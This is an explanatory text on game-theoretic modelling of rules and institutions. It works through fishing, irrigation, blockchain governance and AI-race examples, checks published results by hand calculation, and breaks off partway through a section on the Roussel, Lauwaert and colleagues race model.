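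A tighter ban, on defecting twice in a row, would add nothing in a three-round game, because a player could still defect in the first and third rounds. In a long game, it would raise the average score per round to about 4.5, compared with about 4 under the original ban and 3 with no rule. A what-if analysis can therefore mislead if the analyst shortens the game to keep the tree small.

A further set of priority-2 rules lifts the ban and changes what happens when both players defect. A coin toss now gives one of them 9 and the other 0. Montes and colleagues meant this to represent two countries that both keep polluting until extreme weather damages one of them and the other profits. Both players go back to defecting in every round. After two rounds, there is a 50% chance that they have 9 each and a 50% chance that one has 18 and the other 0. A payoff table would show only the expected payoff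 from mutual defection, 4.5 each, so the engine builds a tree even for a single round to show the separate outcomes.

### The fishing game

Fisheries were a test case for this kind of analysis long before the software existed. Gardner and Ostrom (1991), in *Rules and Games*, studied real fishing rules from Malaysia, India, Brazil, Turkey and Canada, looking for reforms that lead to equilibria in which some gain and nobody loses. Montes and colleagues coded the version from a 1994 book by Ostrom, Gardner and James Walker.

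Two fishers each leave the shore for one of two spots. The good spot is worth 10 and the poor one 5. If they choose different spots, each keeps their own. If they choose the same spot, each decides whether to stay or leave for the other one, which reduces their payoff by 2. If one stays and the other leaves, they have a spot each. If both stay or both leave, they meet again and fight. The winner gets the spot and the loser gets −6.

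Montes and colleagues made one fisher stronger and the other faster. The figures below instead assume that the two are equally strong and equally fast, which makes the game easier to follow. They come from a separate hand calculation, not from the paper.

With no rule, two players who meet at the good spot can each stay or leave. If both stay, each has an even chance of 10 or −6, which averages 2. If one leaves, the leaver gets 5 − 2 = 3 and the other gets 10. If both leave, they fight over the poor spot and each averages −0.5 − 2 = −2.5.

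| At the good spot | B stays | B leaves |
|---|---|---|
| **A stays** | 2, 2 | 10, 3 |
| **A leaves** | 3, 10 | −2.5, −2.5 |

Each fisher would rather do the opposite of the other. In the symmetric equilibrium, where both use the same strategy, each stays with a probability *p* that makes the other indifferent:

2*p* + 10(1 − *p*) = 3*p* − 2.5(1 − *p*).

This gives *p* = 25/27, or about 0.93, and each fisher expects about 2.59.

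At the poor spot, staying is less attractive. If both fishers stay, they average −0.5 each, and if both leave, they average 0. If only one leaves, the leaver gets 10 − 2 = 8 and the one who stays gets 5. The same method gives a 10/27 (about 0.37) probability of staying and an expected payoff of about 2.96.

Now go back to the shore. Let *g* be the probability that a fisher heads for the good spot. The two destinations are equally attractive when

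2.59*g* + 10(1 − *g*) = 5*g* + 2.96(1 − *g*),

so *g* is about 0.745 and each fisher expects about 4.5.

The fishers both choose the good spot with probability 0.745² ≈ 0.555, and 86% of those meetings end in a fight. They both choose the poor spot with probability 0.255² ≈ 0.065, and 53% of those meetings do. Together that makes a fight about 51% of the time. (The game also has lopsided equilibria, in which one fisher always gets the good spot, and predicting behaviour means choosing among them.)

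Under the **first-to-arrive** rule, fishers who head for the same spot race to it, and the loser has to leave. If both head for the good spot, each has an even chance of 10 or 3, an average of 6.5, which beats the 5 from going straight to the poor spot. The good spot is better still if the other fisher heads for the poor one. Both therefore race for the good spot, and the loser always makes a wasted trip, but they never fight.

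Under the first-to-announce rule, one fisher, chosen at random, names a spot before anyone leaves the shore and has a right to it if they go there directly. The announcer names the good spot and gets 10. The other fisher would lose any race for it and end up with 3, so they go to the poor spot and get 5. Without that right, the fishers would race on equal terms, and the other fisher would ignore the announcement because racing for the good spot would give them an expected payoff of 6.5 rather than 5.

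| Rule | Fights | Average payoff per fisher | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | About 51% | 4.5 | 9 |
| First to arrive | None | 6.5 | 13 |
| First to announce | None | 7.5 (10 and 5) | 15 |

The two spots can yield at most 15, and only the announcement rule achieves this. The fishers still end the day unequal, with 10 and 5, but a race for the good spot leaves them further apart, with 10 and 3. Choosing the announcer at random evens out the difference over many days.

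### Checking the published result

Montes and colleagues report the same ranking. With no rule, more than half of play in their solution ends in violence, which they round to about 50% in their 2023 summary. Under the first-to-arrive rule, both fishers race for the good spot and the faster one wins 62% of the time. Under the first-to-announce rule, the announcer honestly names the good spot and the other fisher goes elsewhere.

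Their published probabilities for the case without a rule add up to 51%, the same as in the hand calculation. This is a coincidence, and the published figure is wrong. Montes (2021), in *A Computational Model of the Institutional Analysis and Development Framework*, an earlier report on the system, printed the fishers' attributes. Alice has a strength of 5 and Bob has 3, so the stronger fisher wins five fights in eight. If both stay at the good spot, Alice averages

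(5/8) × 10 + (3/8) × (−6) = 4,

and she would get only 3 by leaving. If Bob leaves, she gets 10 by staying and about −1.1 by leaving too. Alice should therefore always stay. Yet the published solution has her leaving 18% of the time while Bob always stays, so it isn't an equilibrium.

The violence disappears when the game is solved exactly. Bob knows that Alice will stay at the good spot. If he went there too, he would get 0 on average by fighting her and 3 by leaving, so he goes straight to the poor spot for 5, and they never meet. With these fishers, the game without any rule is already as peaceful and productive as the game with an announcer.

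The likely cause is the solver. It searches numerically for strategies that leave the players as little as possible to gain by changing, and it can stop before that gain reaches zero. At a meeting at the good spot, Alice's mistake lowers her payoff by only about 0.2 on average, but this small error changes the forecast from no fights to fights half the time. Checking each player's alternatives at each meeting takes minutes and would have caught the mistake.

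The corrected result also shows that the case for regulation depends on how evenly matched the fishers are. Only a fisher who wins more than 9/16 of fights (about 56%) does better by fighting for the good spot than by leaving it. Once either fisher is that strong, the other gives way and the predicted violence disappears. The 51% figure applies to closely matched fishers who play the symmetric equilibrium. Similarly, under the first-to-arrive rule, a fisher with less than a 2/7 chance of winning the race (about 29%) does better to go straight to the poor spot, so a very uneven race wastes no trips.

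Enforcement is another weak point in the comparison. The ASL version of first to arrive is regimented, meaning the loser of the race has no option to stay, so it was bound to end the fighting. Equally matched fishers might obey the rule even if they could break it, since a loser who expects the winner to stay gets 3 by leaving and 2 by fighting. Alice, however, is stronger than Bob but slower. If she loses the race and expects Bob to stay, she gets 4 by fighting and 3 by leaving, so she has a reason to break the rule unless the expected penalty is above 1. Nobody on open water can make staying impossible, so a version with sanctions would be a more useful test of this rule.

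### What the system cannot express

ASL has no information rules. Players can't see each other's moves within a round, but once the round ends they all know everything that happened, including the results of chance moves. This is enough for modelling the fishers, or two firms that choose at the same time, but not for most oversight of AI developers, where a company knows about a fault that its auditor may miss and the regulator hears only what the auditor reports. An information rule such as "The board committee receives the auditor's report" would have no effect in ASL, because the committee would already know what the report contains. Montes and colleagues left such rules out because they expected them to make the games much more complex.

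The *Game Description Language* (GDL), an older notation, does better here. Computer scientists developed it for programs that play games they have never seen before, and its second version, GDL-II, allows hidden information. It also allows chance moves, but only with equal probabilities, so an inspection rate of 40% needs a workaround. GDL suits regulation less well in other ways, because it treats the whole description as the "rules" and doesn't separate what a legislature can change from what it can't. It also has no priorities between rules, so a new regulation can't simply override an old one.

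The engine also assigns players and roles only once, before play begins, so an auditor can't lose the position halfway through and a new firm can't enter the market. A modeller can partly work around this by recording a dismissal as a fact and writing a choice rule that gives a dismissed auditor no actions. Similarly, the announcer in the fishing game is chosen at random before the tree starts, so that choice isn't a branch of the tree. The published solution covers only the case in which Bob announces, and an analyst who wants the average across both cases has to build the other game as well.

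ASL also doesn't specify how players decide. Montes and colleagues deliberately left this out so that an analyst can apply the same solver to any game or replace it with a different model of behaviour. MAIA, an earlier system that also builds on Ostrom's framework, instead generates an agent-based simulation, in which simulated individuals follow decision rules that the modeller has to supply afresh for each case. This takes more work and makes results harder to compare between cases. But a simulation run follows only one course of events, while ASL's engine has to construct all possible courses.

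The computation needed to construct every possible course of play grows exponentially with the number of players, control rules and rounds. Three rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma have 4³ = 64 possible courses of play. With ten firms that each test or skip, one round has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations and three rounds have about a billion. If an inspector might catch each firm that skips, every firm has three possible results per round, and three rounds have about 200 trillion combinations. Many of these differ only in *which* firms skipped. If the firms are identical, it would be enough to count how many skipped, but the engine builds a separate branch for each combination.

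Montes and colleagues point out that several computers can build different rounds at the same time, which saves time but doesn't make the tree smaller. Tree size also limits backward induction. For turn-taking games, its running time is proportional to the size of the tree, but Shoham and Leyton-Brown note that the tree for chess has around 10¹⁵⁰ nodes. A statute covering a dozen developers, several auditors and annual reviews is far too large to model as a single tree, so an analyst has to simplify it or divide it into smaller games and join them.

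## Assembling a large institution from smaller games

An oversight scheme for AI developers might require an internal review, then an outside audit, then a board decision and finally a licence. Each procedure is small enough to model as a game, even if a single game tree for all of them would be too large. Compositional game theory lets an analyst model the procedures separately and then join the models, much as programmers assemble software from modules.

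### Games with connections

The building block is an *open game*, which has defined inputs and outputs so that it can connect to other games. *Institutions under composition* (Tan, 2022) describes four connections. Information about earlier moves comes in, and the players' moves go out to later games. Payoffs travel in the opposite direction. The game receives the payoffs that result from its players' moves and passes back any payoffs it creates for earlier games. In the oversight scheme, the audit receives a model from the internal review and sends a report to the board. A bad report lowers the payoff passed back to the company, which could have reviewed the model more carefully.

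Each connection has a *type*, meaning the kind of information it carries. The software rejects a connection that would feed an audit report into a game whose input is a licence fee.

Frey and colleagues combine open games with four operations. The examples in the table come from the imaginary oversight scheme.

| Operation | What the analyst does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Substitution | Replaces one part with another that has the same types of input and output | An outside audit in place of an internal one |
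| Sequence | Feeds the output of one game into the next | The board receives the auditor's report |
| Parallel play | Runs games side by side | Two companies undergo audits at the same time |
| Branching | Lets the result of one game determine which game comes next | Dangerous models go to a hearing, others to release |

Games are easier to combine than their solutions. Tan models a sales contract in which the seller decides whether goods rejected by the buyer are defective. If this clause is modelled alone, the seller never admits a defect, because admitting one costs money. The seller may have a reason to be honest once the model includes a warranty or the hope of future orders. *Compositional game theory* (2016), which set out the theory of open games, notes that there is no general reason why the equilibria of the parts should determine those of the whole. The theory therefore assesses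 each part in its environment, by checking whether any player would gain by changing strategy, given the inputs from earlier games and the payoffs returned from later ones.

Assembling a game from smaller ones makes it easier to describe and revise. Frey and colleagues' model of a carbon market has an allocation of emission permits, a round of production, a resale market and a second round of production, and both production rounds can use the same module. Software can assemble the 995,328 possible combinations of clauses in Tan's sales contract from a small library of clause models, but a person still has to supply the payoffs.

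Checking a proposed set of strategies can also take little computation. Thirty farmers with two actions each can produce 2³⁰ outcomes, or about a billion. If the game has no chance events, an analyst can test one plan in 31 runs, one for the plan as proposed and one for each farmer's alternative action. Finding every equilibrium could still require checking about a billion plans. Frey and colleagues state that the method does not add equilibria or make existing ones faster to find, and that a large game may still have hundreds.

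CyberCat Institute's *a software engine for game theoretic modelling part 2* (2022) illustrates both the benefit and the limit of building a model from smaller games. The institute maintains the main software for open games, and the paper models a simplified procedure from the blockchain Ethereum. Two validators vote on which block of transactions should come next, and each earns a reward if their vote matches the chain that wins. To change a validator's payment, the modeller edits only one module. However, if an attacker releases a late block to compete with an honest one, it is an equilibrium for both validators to vote for the honest block, and also for both to vote for the attacker's.

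The original theory could not handle chance or private information. *Bayesian open games* (Bolt, Hedges and Zahn, 2019) extended it to cover both, which matters for oversight because a company often knows things about its model that the auditor doesn't. An open game records the order in which players move and what each one sees, but not when they move, so modelling an auditor's choice of when to publish a report still needs a workaround.

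The software is basically an equilibrium checker. The analyst proposes strategies, and the software lists the decisions that a player could improve. *From Equilibrium Checking to Learning with the Open Game Engine* (CyberCat Institute, 2025) describes how the developers adapted it so that strategies improve through repeated play, and tried this on ticket prices with a major airline.

### Farmers along a canal

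Ostrom and her colleagues compared hundreds of small irrigation systems in Nepal, where farmers at the head of a canal can take water before it reaches those at the tail. Some communities take turns by day or season. Others hire a monitor, whom they may pay with a fixed fee, a share of the crop or the penalties collected. Frey and colleagues modelled several of these arrangements by reusing one small game, the plot. Its inputs are the farmer, the water level and, where there is a monitor, whether the monitor is working. Its output is the water left for the next plot.

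The simplest version has three plots and 10 units of water. Each farmer can "crack" the gate and take 2 units, or "flood" the field and take up to 5. If everyone cracks, the level is 10, 8 and 6 as the water reaches the three plots, so each farmer could get 5 by flooding instead. If everyone floods, the first two take all the water. This is an equilibrium, because the first two would lose 3 each by cracking and the third gets nothing either way. (For the same reason, there is another equilibrium in which the first two flood and the third cracks.)

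Now add an outside monitor, who can work at a cost of 1 or shirk. A working monitor receives 20% of the water each farmer draws, and a farmer who floods loses a further 70% as punishment. With the monitor at work, a farmer gets

- 2 × (1 − 0.2) = 1.6 by cracking, and
- 5 × (1 − 0.2 − 0.7) = 0.5 by flooding.

All three therefore crack. The monitor collects 0.2 × 6 = 1.2, which leaves 0.2 after the cost of working, and would get nothing by shirking. Frey and colleagues' code confirms this is an equilibrium. A hand calculation shows it is the only one, because working gains the monitor at least 0.2 whatever the farmers do.

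| | Farmer 1 | Farmer 2 | Farmer 3 | Monitor | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No monitor | 5 | 5 | 0 | – | 10 |
| Paid monitor and punishment | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 0.2 | 5 |

The farmers now do equally well, but the total has halved. Four units of water stay in the canal, where they have no value in the model, and monitoring takes another unit. That water would be useful if there were two more plots downstream.

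Neither the pay nor the punishment works alone. Without the punishment, flooding brings in 5 × 0.8 = 4, so the farmers flood even when the monitor is working. Without the pay, the monitor loses 1 by working, so the monitor shirks and the farmers flood. Frey and colleagues tried many variations and similarly found that no single mechanism produced a unique equilibrium in which all the farmers take the same amount. They had to combine several incentives. In the most common equilibrium without random choices, the farmer at the head of the canal takes too much.

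That finding holds only for a single season. Real farmers meet again every year, and a farmer who would gain by flooding this season may hold back for fear of what the neighbours might do next season.

Reuse also makes the models in this family easier to change. In a conventional payoff table for three farmers and a monitor, changing the cost of monitoring means rewriting 8 of the 16 outcomes, and changing the punishment means rewriting 7. In the open game, each change means editing a single number.

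Splitting a game into parts can hide that one person controls two of them. Frey and colleagues' appendix includes a version with four farmers, 8 units of water and the first farmer as monitor. Their software searched all 32 combinations of non-random strategies and reported one equilibrium, in which the monitor works and everyone cracks. The first farmer then gets 1.6 from the plot and 0.2 × 8 − 1 = 0.6 from monitoring, a total of 2.2. Shirking alone would lower that total to 2 and flooding alone would lower it to 1.7, but doing both would raise it to 5, so the reported outcome is not an equilibrium when the same person makes both choices.

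The search missed this because the software tests each decision with all the others held fixed, including other decisions by the same player. Tan notes that an open game sends payoffs back to decisions and doesn't keep track of players, so the software needs extra bookkeeping to record who holds which role. That bookkeeping evidently didn't cover a player changing several decisions at once. When a farmer makes both decisions, the reported outcome is not a Nash equilibrium.

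Making the last farmer the monitor solves the problem. Only 2 units reach the last plot when the others crack, so neglecting both duties brings in 2, which is less than 2.2. Frey and colleagues use the same principle in a more elaborate arrangement. The farmers take turns as monitor, and the monitor gets a field at the tail of the canal, which receives enough water only if everyone upstream complies.

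### Letting one game choose the next

Branching can model how a policy comes about as well as how it works. Hurwicz imagined a landlord and a worker whose contract depends on earlier stages of the game. In Frey and colleagues' version, an outside decision maker chooses between a fixed wage and a piece rate, which pays the worker according to output. Each contract is a separate open game, and only the chosen one is played.

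Suppose, with invented figures, that hard work produces 14 but takes effort the worker counts as a loss of 3, while light work produces 6 and involves no such loss. A piece rate of half the output gives the worker 7 − 3 = 4 for hard work and 3 for light work, so the worker works hard. A fixed wage of 5 gives the worker no reason to work hard if the landlord can't observe effort. If the landlord can observe it and pays only for hard work, the worker gets 5 − 3 = 2 for hard work and nothing for light work.

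| Contract | Worker's effort | Landlord gets | Worker gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Piece rate | Hard | 7 | 4 |
| Fixed wage, effort hidden | Light | 1 | 5 |
| Fixed wage, effort visible | Hard | 9 | 2 |

A decision maker who favours the landlord chooses the piece rate while effort is hidden and the wage once it becomes visible. One who favours the worker does the opposite. New technology for observing work can therefore change the contract even if the decision maker's preferences stay the same. The analyst can also replace the decision maker with a vote without changing either contract.

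A legislature that must choose between licensing AI developers and making them liable for harm faces a problem with the same structure. Better tests for dangerous capabilities would make more of the developers' conduct visible, which could change which regime the legislature prefers.

### Rules that change the rules

The landlord chooses a contract only once, but many institutions can keep revising their rules, including the rules for revision. In *Rules and Rule Breaking, Institutions and Institutional Change*, Muthoo and Shepsle (2017) ask whether this makes "the rules of the game" too unstable a foundation for the study of institutions. One response is to treat the current rules as part of the state of the game, so that an amendment becomes another move.

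Talmon and Elem (2026), in *Cardano's Voltaire Governance*, propose a model of this kind for Cardano, a blockchain whose users vote on its technical rules and on spending from a shared treasury. In July 2026 the treasury held about 1.47 billion units of Cardano's currency, ADA, worth about $235 million. Three bodies vote: representatives to whom ADA holders delegate their votes, the operators who run the network, and a committee that checks proposals against a constitution. The model, which Talmon and Elem call a *governance kernel*, has five parts.

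| Part | Meaning | Example from Cardano |
|---|---|---|
| Bodies | Who votes | Representatives, operators, committee |
| Types | Kinds of proposal | Treasury withdrawal |
| Policy | The votes that each type needs | At least 67% of representatives' votes |
| Effect | What changes if a proposal passes | The treasury balance falls |
| σ (sigma) | The current settings | Threshold = 67% |

The kernel receives the vote counts for a proposal, applies the policy, and updates the settings if the proposal passes. The next proposal then faces the new settings. In Talmon and Elem's example, the representatives vote to raise their own threshold from 67% to 75%. A coalition with 70% of the votes could pass that change but could not reverse it. The same coalition could instead lower the threshold to 51%, lose more than a quarter of its support and still control every later vote. (The example leaves out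 the committee, which must also approve such changes under Cardano's actual rules.)

Talmon and Elem want to use the kernel to check that certain properties hold after any sequence of amendments, for example that nobody can drain the treasury. Cardano's representatives vote on a withdrawal limit, which was 350 million ADA for 2025. With no new income, spending at that rate would empty the treasury in a little over four years. The limit prevents sudden depletion but not slow depletion. A proof that the treasury can never run out would also have to cover votes to raise the limit.

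Another property to check is that some body can always propose amendments. Cardano's representatives and operators can dismiss the whole committee, which blocks every proposal that needs its approval until they elect a new one. The election doesn't need the committee's approval. If it did, a dismissal would block those proposals permanently, and a checker that explores all reachable states should find this problem before anyone votes on the design.

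Talmon and Elem also ask whether repeated amendments eventually settle or keep cycling. A similar question arises when the rules are fixed. *Programmable Participatory Governance* (2026) models a proposal as passing through seven states, with a table of the events that move it from one to the next. A veto sends the proposal back to the start, so a determined proposer and opposition might repeat the cycle indefinitely.

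Little of the Cardano project exists so far. Talmon and Elem call the kernel executable, but they provide only a definition and a simplified example. The definition needs repair before it can run. It assigns one effect to each type of proposal, so withdrawals of 1 million and 100 million ADA would reduce the treasury by the same amount. Its policy takes only the vote counts as input, so it can't take account of a threshold changed by an amendment. Adding the missing inputs would fix both faults. The simulator, its calibration against real votes and the proofs are goals for future research. The proofs might build on a 2024 specification of Cardano's ledger, cited in *Properties of UTxO Ledgers and Programs Implemented on Them* (2025) and written in Agda, a language for machine-checked proofs.

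Even a finished kernel would take votes as an input, so it could show what a 67% majority could do but not whether one would form. In March 2026, holders had delegated only about 15.7% of the ADA in circulation, so a 67% majority needed roughly 10.5% of the currency. The twenty largest representatives held 63.6% of the active votes, just short of the threshold. Over the eleven months to August 2025, 94% of holders who had delegated their votes never switched representative. To estimate the danger to the treasury, an analyst would need to predict whether these twenty representatives would vote together, and whether their supporters would leave them if they did.

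## Predicting what the players will do and scoring the outcome

A game tree shows what the players can do and what they get for it. To predict what they will do, an analyst must make assumptions about how they choose, and different assumptions can give different predictions for the same tree.

### A custom that the tree doesn't show

In the fishing game with no rule, two equally matched fishers fight about half the time if they play the symmetric equilibrium, though the game has other equilibria. The next calculation uses the same fishers and does not come from Montes and colleagues.

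Suppose both fishers expect A to take the good spot and to stay there if B turns up. B gets 5 by going to the poor spot. If B went to the good spot instead, B would have to leave and would end up with 3. A already has 10, the most anyone can get. Neither gains by changing, so this is an equilibrium, with a total of 15 and no fights. The reverse, with B at the good spot, is also an equilibrium. The fishers can also alternate from day to day, which gives each an average of 7.5.

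The case for a new rule therefore depends on whether the fishers already have such a custom. Without one, the first-to-announce rule raises the total from 9 to 15. If they already take turns, that rule adds nothing, and the first-to-arrive rule lowers the total from 15 to 13 because it gives B a reason to abandon the custom and race for the good spot.

The game tree is the same with and without the custom, so studying it more closely won't show whether the custom exists. A record of last season's fights might, although a lack of fights could also mean that one fisher is much stronger.

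This problem is fairly common. *A dynamic over games drives selfish agents to win-win outcomes* (Frey and Atkisson, 2019) considers all 144 games in which two players have two actions each and strictly rank the four outcomes. If players cannot choose at random, three-quarters of these games have one equilibrium, an eighth have none and an eighth have two. With many players, about a quarter of games have two or more.

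### Choosing among equilibria

Subgame perfection is the usual first filter, and it works well when a prediction depends on threats, but here it removes nothing important. B's belief that A would stay is reasonable, because a fisher who expects the other to leave does best by staying. The customs therefore pass the test, as does the equilibrium that has fights. One argument for the symmetric equilibrium is that identical players with no shared history have no way to decide who gives way, but fishers from the same village usually have a shared history.

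A designer can avoid having to choose by looking for rules under which every equilibrium is acceptable, which economists call *full implementation*. In the 1970s, Eric Maskin worked out which goals allow it. His main condition, *monotonicity*, requires that if a goal selects an outcome and preferences then change, the goal must still select that outcome unless some player now prefers an alternative to it that they did not prefer before. If a goal violates this condition, no game form has Nash equilibria that match it.

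The first-to-announce rule achieves full implementation, because the announcer can always secure the good spot and every equilibrium therefore yields 15 without a fight. In the example of the two firms and the safety test, an expected fine above 3 also achieves it, because both firms then always run the test. Full implementation is a cautious standard, and a community with a reliable custom may spend resources guarding against an equilibrium that it would never have reached.

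All of this assumes that players never make mistakes. *Quantal response equilibrium*, which Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey introduced in 1995, assumes that they choose better options more often but not always, and that they allow for one another's errors. In the standard version, a firm tests with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−λ*d*)),

where *d* is how much more it expects to earn by testing than by skipping, and exp(*x*) means *e* to the power *x*. If λ is 0, the firm tosses a coin. As λ grows, the firm comes closer to always taking the better option.

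With an expected fine of 4, testing is better than skipping by 1 when the rival tests and by 2 when it skips, so the Nash prediction is that both firms always test. The quantal response prediction with λ = 1 is that each firm tests only about 77% of the time. Raising the expected fine to 6 leaves the Nash prediction unchanged but raises the quantal response prediction to 95%. A designer who expects mistakes therefore has a reason to set penalties well above the minimum. λ is difficult to find, and it has to be estimated from data on how similar players behaved in similar situations.

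### Players who copy

*Evolutionary dynamics* asks less of the players. They don't solve the game; they look at how others are doing and copy those who do better. A common formula for the probability that one player adopts another's strategy is

1 / (1 + exp(−β × (the other's payoff − own payoff))).

It looks like the quantal response formula, but that one compares a player's own two options, while this one compares two players' results.

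One example is a large market in which firms meet rivals at random and the expected fine is 2.5, slightly too small. If 90% of firms test, those that test earn 5.6 on average and those that skip testing earn 6.0. With β = 1, a tester that compares payoffs with a skipper switches with probability 1 / (1 + exp(−0.4)), or about 60%, and a skipper that compares payoffs with a tester switches with probability 40%. With β = 10, these probabilities become 98% and 2%. With either value of β, testing declines until half the firms test and both strategies earn 4. If only 10% test at the start, testing rises to the same level.

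β depends on the unit of payoff, so an analyst who switches from millions to thousands must divide it by a thousand. It can also affect conclusions. Han, Leibo and colleagues (2026), in *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence*, propose evolutionary models for studying AI developers and their regulators. They note that a few players who always cooperate can stabilise cooperation in some models, but that the benefit depends on how strongly payoffs influence copying, which is what β measures.

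Evolutionary models can also show how a custom gets started. *Synthesising Evolutionarily Stable Normative Systems* (Morales, Wooldridge and colleagues, 2017) simulates cars that meet at junctions. A car that goes while the other stops gets 1, a car that stops gets 0.7, and both get 0 if they collide. Drivers can follow four norms: never give way, always give way, give way to the right, and give way to the left. Where everyone gives way to the right, a driver goes half the time and stops half the time, averaging 0.85. With the same payoffs, a newcomer who always gives way would average 0.7, one who never does 0.5, and one who gives way to the left 0.35. No newcomer does better, so the norm is *evolutionarily stable*. Giving way to the left is equally stable, and which norm takes over depends on how many drivers follow each at the start.

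Similarly, if the fishers can tell each other apart, say by home harbour, a custom about who gets the good spot can spread and last. If they can't, copying leads to about 75% of trips heading for the good spot, and the fights of the symmetric equilibrium return. Powers, Ekárt and Lewis use the same method to study when the members of a group will put effort into maintaining their institution.

Copying plausibly describes how thousands of fishers or small firms behave. It describes a handful of AI developers less well, because each has few rivals to observe and can pay people to think ahead. Backward induction may describe them better. An analyst who is unsure can solve the game under both assumptions and see whether the recommended rule changes.

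### Scoring the end states

Once a prediction gives each end state *z* a probability *P*(*z*), the analyst chooses a criterion *m*(*z*) and computes its expected value:

score = Σ *P*(*z*) × *m*(*z*).

If *m* is the sum of payoffs, the score is the expected total. If *m* is 1 when somebody gets hurt and 0 otherwise, the score is the probability of harm. If *m* is the lowest payoff in each end state, the score is the average payoff of whichever player does worse each time. To measure how the worse-off player does in the long run, the analyst instead averages each player's payoff and then takes the lower average, which can give a different result.

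| | Total | Chance of a fight | Worse-off fisher, typical day | Worse-off fisher, long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rule, no custom | 9 | 51% | −0.9 | 4.5 |
| Custom: A always gets the good spot | 15 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| First to arrive | 13 | 0 | 3 | 6.5 |
| First to announce | 15 | 0 | 5 | 7.5 |

The first-to-announce rule is at least as good as the others on every measure. If the boats leave from different harbours and nobody can hear an announcement, the choice is between keeping the custom and racing. The custom has the higher total, 15 against 13. Racing is better for the worse-off fisher in the long run, 6.5 against 5, because B wins half the races. On a typical day, however, the worse-off fisher does better under the custom. Which rule does more for the worst off therefore depends on whether outcomes are scored over the long run or on a typical day.

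Inequality measures need similar care. Frey and Atkisson use the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same payoff and approaches 1 as one player takes everything. For payoffs of 10 and 5 it is about 0.17, and for 10 and 3 about 0.27. The coefficient is also 0 when everyone is equally badly off, and it doesn't work when payoffs are negative. If a fight leaves the fishers with 10 and −6, the formula gives 2, which is outside the 0 to 1 range.

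In their study, the criterion players use to compare games also affects which institutions emerge. Simulated players repeatedly switch to a slightly different game that they prefer. Both players rank the same outcome first in a quarter of the 144 games. Among the games where players stop switching, they agree on the best outcome in half if they look only at their own payoffs, in all if they also care about the combined payoff, and in none if they care about being ahead of the other player.

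### Regions instead of points

Many payoffs in AI governance are guesses, unlike a catch of fish, which analysts can measure. In a *sensitivity analysis*, analysts vary the guesses and report the range of values over which a conclusion holds.

In the game in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), two developers who always act safely expect a payoff of 59 each. Two who always act unsafely expect 68(1 − *p*), where *p* is the chance that they lose everything because of their accumulated risk. Safety is better for the pair when *p* is above 9/68, or about 13%. Reporting this threshold is more useful than assuming a value for *p*, because an analyst who assumed 10% would conclude that the developers have no shared problem to solve, and one who assumed 15% would conclude that they do.

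Simulations can sometimes supply missing payoffs. *LLM-augmented empirical game theoretic simulation for social-ecological systems* describes how to estimate payoffs from simulated behaviour and then look for equilibria in the estimated game. This makes sense for farmers who share water, because their crops and costs are familiar. Nobody has comparable data on a catastrophe that has never happened, so race models can do little more than describe the possibilities.

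### Two states in a race

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models two states that each choose a baseline or an accelerated route to AGI, defined as AI that can substitute for human thinking on most or all economic and military tasks. The first state to develop AGI gets *A* and the other gets *B*. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the slower state is still first with probability *x*, which is below one half. If either accelerates, both lose *c*, which represents disaster.

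If its rival keeps to the baseline pace, a state that accelerates raises its expected prize by (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) and takes a loss of *c*. With invented values of *A* = 100, *B* = 20 and *x* = 0.25, the expected prize rises by 20. The table shows one state's payoff for three possible losses from disaster.

| | *c* = 10 | *c* = 30 | *c* = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both at baseline | 60 | 60 | 60 |
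| Only this state accelerates | 70 | 50 | 30 |
| Both accelerate | 50 | 30 | 10 |
| Only the rival accelerates | 30 | 10 | −10 |

When the assumed cost is 10, the game is a Prisoner's Dilemma because each state does better by accelerating whatever its rival does, yet both would be better off staying at the baseline than both accelerating. When the cost is 30 or 50 and nothing else changes, it is a coordination game. Each state does best by matching its rival, so mutual restraint and mutual acceleration are both equilibria.

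In the coordination game, a state does better to hold back if it thinks the probability that its rival will also hold back is above (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*)/*c*. This threshold is 67% when the cost *c* is 30 and 40% when it is 50. Wagman (2026) similarly argues in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* that a pact needs enforceable brakes more than it needs trust. In the model, a state doesn't need its rival's goodwill if it is confident that the rival can't accelerate unnoticed.

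If a state has no idea what its rival will do, it might treat both choices as equally likely. The equilibrium this reasoning favours is called *risk-dominant*. Restraint is risk-dominant only if *c* is above 40, twice the gain from accelerating. This threshold follows from the payoffs but is not in the RAND paper by Abraham and colleagues. When *c* is 30, two states that reason this way may both accelerate and get 30 each, although mutual restraint would have given them 60 each. Work by Peyton Young and others in the 1990s gives this prediction some support. In two-action coordination games, populations that usually choose the best reply but occasionally make mistakes spend most of their time at the risk-dominant equilibrium. Two governments that each make one major decision are not such a population, so for them risk dominance is closer to a rule of thumb.

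In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that a race to superintelligence is a coordination game. In their view, a technology powerful enough to give its owner a decisive military advantage would also be powerful enough to provoke a war or escape control, so the assumption that motivates the race also makes it too dangerous to run. A commentary in Fortune (2026) likens US–China competition to a *stag hunt*, in which hunters can catch a stag together or a rabbit each alone. Katzke and Futerman's payoff table contains a slip. When its rival defects, a state gets 2 for cooperating but only 1 for defecting, so cooperation is always better and the trust problem disappears. Swapping the 2 and the 0 in the table restores the game they describe.

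### Does holding back alone reduce the risk?

Raising *c* in Abraham and colleagues' model makes restraint more attractive, but it never eliminates the equilibrium in which both states accelerate. Once its rival accelerates, a state incurs *c* whatever it does, so *c* does not affect its decision. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) extends this reasoning with a model of the AGI race in which waiting does not change the likelihood of catastrophe, and the point at which a state deploys does not depend on how severe the catastrophe would be. The paper contrasts this with nuclear deterrence, where a more destructive war makes a first strike less attractive because waiting preserves the peace.

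Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, reach the opposite conclusion. In their model, if losing control of a superintelligence would be harmful enough, pausing is the better choice even against a rival that races. They measure that harm in multiples of the value of winning safely, and assume that racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. The thresholds below are calculated from their formulas for two states with equal capabilities. The first row uses their assumptions that the winner takes everything and that technological uncertainty is low (0.1 on their scale).

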